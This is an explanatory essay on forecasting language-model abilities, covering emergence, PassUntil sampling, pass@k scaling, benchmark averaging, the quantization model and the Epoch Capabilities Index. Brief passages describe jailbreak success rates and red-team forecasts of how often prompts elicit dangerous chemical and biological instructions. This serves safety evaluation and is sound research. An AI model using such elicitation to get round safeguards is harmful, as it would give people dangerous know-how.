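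They sampled answers because the model's token probabilities don't directly give the chance that an answer will pass. A programming problem has many correct solutions, and a model can write even a single string such as "123" with several different token sequences.

Such a small r makes the estimates rough and, on average, too high. If the true rate on a question is 0.1% and sampling stops at the first pass, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because an early pass raises the estimate much more than a late one lowers it. The rates Hu and colleagues report for two programming problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests they used a fixed number of samples there. If so, this bias doesn't affect their programming results.

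To forecast larger models, they derived what they call a task scaling law:

PU(N) = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants fitted to the data. This has the same form as the mirage paper's formula for exact match, and OpenAI had used a similar one to forecast GPT-4's coding score. It assumes that a strong enough model would be almost certain of every token in the answer, and that the loss falls at the same rate on all of those tokens. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend:

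log(−log PU) = log c − α × log N

Hu and colleagues trained seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on code, and another seven on a mixture of code and text. In each series, they fitted the law to the six smaller models and used it to predict the performance of the largest. They evaluated the models on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems with automatic tests, and on two BIG-Bench tasks: reasoning about dates and naming films from emoji.

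The researchers made forecasts in two ways. They fitted one curve to the average score, or fitted a curve to each question and then averaged the results. Pass rates can grow very differently from question to question. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, it was zero for the three smallest models and then 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.8% for the next three. An average over both would hide the growth on the harder problem. When a question had too few passes to fit a curve, the researchers predicted the loss on its reference answer and converted that into a pass rate, so the question-by-question forecasts rely partly on a smooth metric as well as on extra samples.

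| Test | Training data | Actual score of the 2.4-billion model | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result is the forecast in the top row, which was off by only 0.05% of the actual score. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because measuring a 6% pass rate that precisely would take tens of millions of samples, and 10,000 samples on each of 164 problems is only 1.64 million. The question-by-question forecast for Emoji Movie was 19% too high, which was less accurate than the simpler forecast from the average.

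An error of 19% is still impressive for a score this small, because a single pass through the 41 Emoji Movie questions would have given the 2.4-billion-parameter model a zero about 90% of the time. But that model, the largest tested, was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and its scores on the two BIG-Bench tasks were still far below the steep part of the curve. The experiment shows that growth near zero can follow a predictable line over a small range of model sizes, but not that the same line would accurately forecast scores at 24 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues list the lack of larger models among their limitations.

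### Growth faster than the formula

Hu and colleagues also tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model sees four examples of an odd rule, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and has to apply it to a new case. On five of the eight, performance improved faster and faster relative to the scaling law as the models grew, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. A straight line drawn through the smaller models' results would have forecast too low a score for the larger models. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never passed, even with 100,000 samples per question.

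Hu and colleagues prove that, under their scaling law, having to get every step of a long task right would bend the line the other way. Suppose each step's success rate follows the law, with its own α. As models grow, the steps that improve quickly stop causing failures, and the slowest one increasingly sets the pace. Progress on the whole task therefore slows relative to the law. (The raw score can still rise steeply, as p^K does.)

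They suggest instead that a model contains several "circuits", or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task, and that one that improves faster with model size eventually takes over. A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better, but this was to be expected, because it has four adjustable constants where the original law has two, and there were at most seven models to fit. Hu and colleagues call their check of this idea superficial. More evidence for the bend would also help, since each task had only 20 questions.

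If the bend is real, more samples would turn a row of zeros into a smooth rising curve, but forecasts based on that curve would still be too low.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

Other researchers have studied how often a fixed model succeeds when it gets many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single question with pass rate p:

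pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is roughly k times the pass rate for a single attempt, as long as that product is small. A model with a 0.01% pass rate therefore has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of mathematics problems, Pythia-160M, which is smaller still, went from 0.27% to 57%. But more attempts don't always reveal a hidden ability. No model in the Pythia family, which goes up to 12 billion parameters, solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

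If Gemma-2B had had the same 0.02% chance on every programming problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them, not 7.1%. Its successes must have been concentrated on a small share of the problems. That unevenness also explains an odd pattern in the data. On any one question, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Yet across a whole benchmark, success often follows a much slower power law, with constants a and b that depend on the model and the test:

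−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to the hardest questions. After k attempts, the questions still unsolved are mostly those with pass rates below about 1/k. If the share of questions with a pass rate below x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b). If b is 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by a factor of about three. The researchers also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the number of attempts requires this pattern among the hardest questions. This explains why one version of Llama 3 didn't follow a power law in an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreaks succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there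 were no very hard cases left over.

Forecasters can use this to predict the effect of many attempts from relatively few. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticised the usual method of fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes. The points on the line reuse the same samples, so their errors are related, and the power law that the line represents may hold only at values of k too large to measure with the samples available. They instead fitted a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the pass rates of all the questions, and took more samples from the hardest ones. With 10,000 samples in total, they predicted the results of taking 10,000 samples per question much more accurately than earlier methods did.

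When a model has never solved a question, no finite number of samples can show whether its pass rate is tiny or exactly zero, so the method has to assume one or the other. It uses a beta distribution, which excludes a pass rate of exactly zero, and so it treats even questions the model can never solve as ones it would solve eventually. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, so the method doesn't apply to models that learn from their earlier failures.

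The larger problem for the dispute over emergence is that these laws describe giving the same model more attempts, not making the model larger. Brown and colleagues did find that the curves for different model sizes within a family had roughly the same shape but were shifted sideways, as if a larger model were a smaller one with more attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) combines training compute and attempts in one formula by making p depend on compute, much as Hu and colleagues make it depend on parameters. But the formula is a good approximation only while k × p is well below 1. Beyond that range, it gives success rates that fall as attempts increase, which is impossible.

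### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer may also want to know about behaviour that never appeared in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a few hundred prompts to try to predict how a model would respond to the worst of tens of thousands. For each prompt they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be well above zero for some prompts even if every response in the test was harmless.

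They then looked at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. In a sample of 1,000, the highest represents the worst prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents the worst in 100. Extreme value theory suggests that −log p, where p is the worst prompt's probability, should shrink by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the probability is one in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000, −log p has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third twice more, the probability rises to about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

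Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their sample sizes, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, did worse, underestimating the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten.

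Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from a model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Their predictions of when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. All the forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, and none extended beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses another method to estimate rare behaviour and claims accuracy only for probabilities that direct sampling could also measure. Like the laws for repeated attempts, these methods forecast what happens when an existing model is used more, but they show that a small sample can contain useful information about events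 that it doesn't include.

### Lucky guesses

Very small success rates can come from luck instead of skill, and sampling more doesn't remove the luck. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, gave a model probability problems whose answers took only 30 possible values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved all of them. Random guessing among the 30 values would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts each.

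Hu and colleagues found that a model could pass some Emoji Movie questions by chance, because film titles such as "It" are common words and counted as correct anywhere in the answer. Small and large models passed these questions about equally often, so the researchers removed them, along with a few date questions that contained their own answers. They also restricted PassUntil to tasks on which guessing almost never works, which excludes multiple choice. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for the same reason.

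Researchers could in principle subtract the guessing rate, but detecting a small improvement over guessing takes many questions. On a test with four options, it takes about 7,500 questions to show that a model's true score is 26% rather than 25%, and about 750,000 to show that it is 25.1%. When guessing never works, 3,000 questions are usually enough to detect a pass rate of 0.1%.

Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a question as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a chosen share of attempts, such as 20%. This filters out lucky guesses but reintroduces a threshold, so a model whose pass rates rise gradually from 15% to 25% will appear to gain the ability all at once. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using 2 to 32 samples per question, so that a model has fewer chances to reach the right answer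 through flawed reasoning. That range is sensible for comparing the reasoning of capable models, but 32 samples are far too few to detect a pass rate of one in 10,000.

### The cost of attempts and of checking them

Small rates are also expensive to measure. Brown and colleagues report that in 2024 one attempt at fixing a real software bug cost $0.0072 with a cheap model and $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, the million attempts needed to measure a rate of one in 10,000 would cost between $7,200 and $170,000 for one model on one benchmark, and longer tasks would cost more.

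A person or program also has to check a million answers, and the most damaging mistake is to accept wrong ones. If a checker passes one wrong answer in 1,000 and the model's true pass rate is one in 10,000, about ten of every eleven passes will be false. The measured rate will then barely change as models improve, until the true rate exceeds the error rate and the score appears to rise suddenly. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that false passes become more common as attempts increase because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving hard ones on which a pass is more likely to be a mistake.

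Automatic checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of several benchmarks for AI agents. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the checker gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking, found that rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly make the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers over formatting or notation. This does less harm to a forecast if it affects all model sizes equally. If small models format their answers worse, the checker will reject more of their correct answers and make the eventual rise look sharper. The review also describes a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which would be a serious flaw in a test of long addition.

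Many tasks have no automatic checker. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, judging 30,000 answers takes 5,000 hours. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a sample of that size gives only a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In RAND's trial of biological attack planning, a team of people had to write a plan to produce each sample.

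## How averaging over many tasks makes progress look smooth

A forecaster who can't collect thousands of samples on one task can combine the scores from many tasks into one. Unlike partial credit, this doesn't change how each task is scored.

### A hundred jumps that add up to a line

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model scores 0 on each task until its training compute reaches that task's threshold, and 1 from then on. The thresholds are evenly spaced on a log scale between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so each is about 12% higher than the one before.

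| Training compute (FLOP) | Average over 100 tasks | Task with a threshold of 10^22.5 | Task with a threshold of 10^23.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10²² | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 10²³ | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 80% | 1 | 1 |

The average rises 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, or about 6 points with every doubling. A forecaster with results up to 10²³ FLOP could extend a straight line through them and correctly predict an average of 80% at 10²⁴.

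The same forecaster could not tell which 20 of the 40 unsolved tasks the larger model will solve. About 138 billion sets of 20 tasks fit the forecast equally well. For any one unsolved task, the forecaster can only predict a 50% chance of success, and will be off by 50 points whether the model succeeds or fails. Across all 100 tasks, the error averages 20 points per task, even though the forecast for the average score is perfect. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues drew the same contrast between general and specific performance.

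Averaging doesn't guarantee a smooth line. If 60 of the 100 thresholds fell within a narrow range of compute, the average would jump by 60 points there. If the thresholds fell at random, the next tenfold increase in compute would unlock about 20 of the 40 remaining tasks, give or take three. On a benchmark with only ten tasks, the typical error in the average would be about 10 points. Adding tasks reduces this error only to the extent that their thresholds are unrelated.

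Real tasks often have something in common, so their scores can jump together. Gopher's score on MMLU jumped even though it is an average over 57 subjects. Every subject uses the same multiple-choice format, so a model that can't match answers to letters will do badly on all of them. Gaps between model sizes probably exaggerated the jump.

### Loss as a sum of separate skills

Pretraining loss is a much broader average than any benchmark, since it covers every token in a large body of text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that its smooth decline is also made up of many small jumps. They made three assumptions:

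- Models learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which the researchers call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model has the smaller model's quanta and some more.
- The quanta differ in how often they help to predict a token, and these frequencies follow a power law.

If the quanta are numbered in the order that models learn them, the share of tokens that depend on quantum k is:

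p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. To get from here to a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues suppose that each token depends on only one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. Once a model has learned n quanta, the only tokens that still cost b are those that depend on later quanta. Adding up their shares gives a total roughly proportional to n^(−α), so:

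L(n) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice the parameters learns twice as many quanta. The loss then follows a power law in model size with the same exponent, α.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in a family of language models. With that exponent, the thousandth quantum would affect only about one token in 22,000. Learning it would barely change the overall loss, but the model would go from failing to passing a test of that skill alone. This could explain why GPT-3's loss on addition fell so much faster than its loss on ordinary text. The theory also allows for gradual progress, because performance on a task that needs many quanta will improve a little at a time if models learn those quanta at widely separated sizes.

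### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial problem to match their assumptions. Each input was a string of zeros and ones. One part specified which of 500 subtasks to do, and the other contained 100 digits. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. They made some subtasks much more common than others, following a power law with an α of 0.4.

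Increasing the size of the network, the amount of data or the length of training reduced the average loss roughly as the theory predicts. Networks succeeded on each subtask only above a certain scale, and they learned the common subtasks first. This shows that sudden gains on individual subtasks can average out to smooth progress. But odd-or-even problems are an especially favourable case, because knowing two of the three digits gives no clue to the answer, which leaves little room for partial progress.

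The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens therefore depend on several quanta. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can imitate any smooth curve. They also didn't repeat the training runs with different random seeds, and they acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

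They then tried to find the quanta. Using the smallest Pythia model, they took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about 1.08, and the researchers measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory but doesn't provide much support for it. Most groups consisted of a single repeated token, and word frequencies in ordinary text also follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so the group sizes might have looked similar even if the theory were false.

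The theory can also be checked against measured scaling exponents. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the loss should fall with the amount of data as a power law with exponent α/(α+1), where α is the exponent for parameters. The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. The Chinchilla formula fits better. Its parameter exponent is 0.34, from which the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and its actual data exponent is 0.28.

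A power law in the loss also doesn't show that this theory is right. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law without assuming one, by supposing that the heights of the barriers to learning new skills are exponentially distributed. Michaud and colleagues themselves call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and say that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also note that skills may build on one another, in which case frequency alone wouldn't determine the order in which a model learns them.

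If the theory is right, it could in principle be used to predict when models will learn a particular skill, which an average over many tasks conceals. Michaud and colleagues suggest basing the prediction on an estimate of how often the skill would help to predict the training text. Their own search for quanta can't do this, because it starts from tokens that a model already predicts well. A forecaster would need some way to identify a skill that no model yet has.

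### Forecasting averages and single tasks

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI found that average scores across many tasks were easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in training compute, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were off by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with about 18 for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

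So averaging reduced the error to about a third. If the errors on 23 tasks were unrelated and each was about 18 points, the error of the average should have been about 4 points. The larger actual error suggests that scores on different tasks tend to be above or below the forecast together, though the comparison is rough because Owen's individual tasks were not all from BIG-Bench Hard. His data also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

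In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 models on six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only 2% of models should exceed after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). They fitted this boundary to models from one period of at least a few months and checked it against models from the next.

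The share of new models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2% on four of the benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. On difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept moving up as later models did better with the same pretraining compute. The researchers estimate that 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining is now enough to score about 70% on BIG-Bench Hard and 54% on the mathematics problems.

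This isn't a replication of Owen's result. The two percentage points refer to the share of models above the boundary, not to errors in their scores. A boundary set far too high would also pass this test, since no model would exceed it, but a second measure that penalises such boundaries was also stable on these four benchmarks. The researchers compared models only at amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so they tested whether the relationship lasts over time, not whether it extends to larger models. Knowing the compute helped somewhat, as the average error in the share across all six benchmarks was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

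### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A simple average of test scores stops being useful when models approach full marks, and replacing the tests makes old and new averages impossible to compare. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to avoid both problems. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale based on 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests.

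The index relies on models that have taken more than one test. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the latter must be harder. Enough of these overlaps let Epoch AI compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark scores. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

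Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
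| Time needed at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

The last row uses the recent pace of the best models. The same steady progress on the index produces a slow climb on WeirdML and a fairly sudden one on ARC-AGI.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time. Epoch AI doesn't use release dates or training compute to calculate the scores, so the trend is a finding about progress that the method didn't assume. It still depends partly on the formula, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, and the line might bend.

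### The trend since September 2024

Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the reasoning and non-reasoning models that set a record when they came out. The best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models improved by about 14 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The reasoning trend also started nearly 5 points above where the non-reasoning trend was at the time.

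A forecaster who extended the non-reasoning line to November 2026 would have predicted a top score of about 146, but the actual top score was 174. This 28-point error is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so using a smooth, broad index didn't prevent a large forecasting error when developers changed how they train models.

Even with hindsight, it is hard to say exactly when the pace changed. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of data going back to 2021 estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures of progress, including the ECI, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well.

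The fourth measure, based on a version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can reward models for getting them right. The faster trend may therefore be weaker evidence about progress on tasks that are hard to check.

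In November 2026 the best score moved above even the faster trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. Epoch AI's trend gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. The new score was about five months ahead of the trend, but at the upper edge of that interval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

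Bogaart and colleagues connect the result with the debate over whether AI is speeding up AI research, but caution that it is "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just adopted a new statistical method, which shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 was up from 166 in Lee's earlier Epoch AI analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A 6-point lead over the trend is large compared with these revisions, but one or two models at the edge of the range aren't enough to establish that the trend has changed again.

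### What a smooth index can forecast

If the trend holds, forecasters can use the index to predict roughly how capable the best models will be at a given date. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an ECI score into an expected score on each benchmark in the index, so forecasters can extend the trend by a year and estimate results on existing tests. A single benchmark with scores near 0% or 100% could not support this kind of prediction.

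The conversion gives the score of a typical model at that level, but individual models have different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Claude Fable 5.1, by 166 to 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored higher, by 167 to 164, so someone choosing between them for programming by overall score would have picked the weaker model.

Tasks outside the index are harder still. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards Epoch applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. Hong later found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models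 to do well on benchmarks. A model can therefore gain points on the index without improving as much at this kind of work.

New abilities are the hardest case, because Epoch AI can place a benchmark on the scale only if models solve at least some of it. If every model scores zero, the benchmark is too hard for even the best model, but the gap could be 5 points or 50. At 14 points a year, models would take about four months to close the smaller gap and about three and a half years to close the larger one.

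## What it would mean for an ability to be predictable

Researchers in this dispute use the word "predictable" for very different achievements. Schaeffer and colleagues used it for a curve through results from four existing models. Hu and colleagues forecast the score of a model 1.6 times the size of their next largest, and Epoch AI extends a trend in overall capability into the coming year. A developer could not use any of these results to determine whether its next model will be able to break into computer networks.

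### A fit is not a forecast

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show the difference. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, put them at 1% for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. Suppose a forecaster had only the first two scores and wanted to predict the third. Many smooth curves pass exactly through two points:

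| Curve through the two smaller models | Forecast for 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Straight line against the logarithm of model size | 32% |
| The mirage paper's formula for exact match | 72% |
| S-curve rising from 0% to 100% | 99% |

All three curves fit the earlier results perfectly, yet their forecasts differ by up to 67 points. After seeing the actual score of 80%, the forecaster could easily find a smooth curve through all three scores, such as an S-curve that levels off just above 80%. But nothing in the two smaller models' scores suggested a ceiling there, so the forecaster could not have used that curve to predict the jump.

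The mirage paper's formula was only 8 points out. That would have been impressive if somebody had published the forecast before OpenAI trained the largest model, but Schaeffer and colleagues published the formula three years after GPT-3. Some of its accuracy is also luck, because a score that rounds to 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would make the forecast anything from 81% to 63%.

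### What a forecaster has to state

Forecasters who want others to be able to check a prediction have to state five things:

- the quantity, such as exact match on a fixed set of sums
- the evidence, such as the scores of every model up to 13 billion parameters
- the reach, such as a model trained with ten times the compute
- the error allowed, such as 10 percentage points either way
- a simple baseline to beat, such as the guess that the next model will score the same as the last one.

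The predicted quantity has to reflect how people will use the model. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that many academic studies of emergence change the model's size but keep the scaffold (the prompts and software around the model) fixed. Better scaffolds or further training might produce larger jumps. If outsiders find a technique that greatly improves a model already on the market, its users suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety. A correct forecast of the model's score with a plain prompt could miss these abilities.

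How far ahead a prediction reaches can be measured in compute or in time. Shah and colleagues expect general capabilities to improve fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase, but not necessarily over time, because AI may speed up the research itself. CSET similarly separates the partly economic question of how large a model companies will train next year from the scientific question of what a model of that size will be able to do. Forecasting abilities by date requires answering both questions.

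The acceptable error depends on what the forecast is for. Shah and colleagues think developers can cope with sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump from complete failure to reliable success in one step would be too large. Developers can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but not to frequent ones. A jump in one narrow skill is less worrying because the model may still lack other skills that a real task requires.

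The baseline matters because some forecasts are easy. Shah and colleagues cite work by Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a larger model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. This tells us what was predicted, from what evidence, how far ahead and how accurately, but judging the forecast also requires knowing how much the average error changed over that range of compute. The forecast was excellent if the error fell by 20 points, but guessing "no change" would have done as well if it fell by only one.

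Shah and colleagues searched the literature on emergence and found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. Always predicting no such jump is therefore a very hard baseline to beat. It would nearly always be right, but it would miss every case that mattered. A useful forecast has to identify the exceptions without too many false alarms.

### Four levels of prediction

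Predictions about abilities fall into four levels, each harder than the one before:

| Level | What the forecaster does | Example from three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | Draws a smooth curve through known scores | Fits a curve to all the GPT-3 models |
| 2. Score forecast | Predicts a larger model's score on a named test | Uses models up to 13 billion parameters to predict the score at 175 billion |
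| 3. Arrival forecast | Predicts the scale at which a named ability becomes usable | Says how large a model must be to get 95% of sums right |
| 4. Discovery forecast | Says which abilities, not yet tested for, will appear | Says, before anyone has tested a language model on sums, that larger ones will learn to add |

A curve with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any set of scores already measured. A correct forecast of a new score is better evidence that an ability is predictable, because the forecast could have been wrong.

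An arrival forecast is harder because the forecaster can't choose how far ahead to look. The ability might arrive after a doubling of compute or a thousandfold increase. The forecaster must also decide what "usable" means. The dangers that most concern Shah and colleagues involve carrying out complex plans. That requires reliable performance, so a score of 50% on each step would probably not be enough. CSET warns that predicting real-world effects from benchmark results may be even harder than predicting the results themselves.

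A discovery forecast doesn't start with a named quantity to predict. Windows on Theory contrasts this with forecasting loss, since researchers may know precisely what loss a model will reach without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't. A forecaster could publish a list of candidate abilities and later count how many appeared, but the list would leave out any ability nobody had imagined. Shah and colleagues suggest releasing models gradually, since users will probably find abilities that the developer missed. This is a sensible way to discover abilities soon after they arrive, but not to predict them.

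The mirage argument is only descriptive. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to a particular task and model family, "when analyzing fixed model outputs". They did make predictions, but these were about the scoring of existing models. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly or when, and that in this sense the abilities "are still unpredictable".

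CSET gives the critics more credit, saying that they could use their smooth metric to directly predict the sudden changes in the original metric. For models they had already tested, they could roughly calculate the original score from the smooth one. That is a useful step towards forecasting scores, but a forecaster would also have to predict the smooth score of a model that didn't yet exist.

### Sharp changes that forecasters can foresee

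A forecaster can still predict a sharp rise in a score if they know the link function, the curve that converts a smooth quantity into that score. Slides on emergent abilities from Stanford (2026) point out that abrupt transitions are common in mathematics, and mention cliques in random graphs. A clique is a group whose members are all connected to one another. Suppose that any two people in a population of a million are friends with a probability of one in 10,000, independently of everyone else. The chance that there are four people who are all friends with one another is about 4%. If the probability of friendship doubles, that chance rises to about 93%. A mathematician can calculate where this jump will happen without looking at any graphs.

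The p^K formula can also predict exact-match scores when its assumptions hold, but a small error in the expected accuracy per token can become a large error in the predicted score.

Sharpness makes score forecasts harder, but it can make arrival forecasts easier to interpret. Take two imaginary abilities that both follow S-curves as compute increases:

| | Sharp ability | Gradual ability |
|---|---|---|
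| Increase in compute that takes the score from 10% to 90% | 3 times | 1,000 times |
| Error in the score if the forecaster puts the midpoint at half the true compute | 44 points | 11 points |
| Extra compute that takes the score from 50% to 60% | 11% | 89% |

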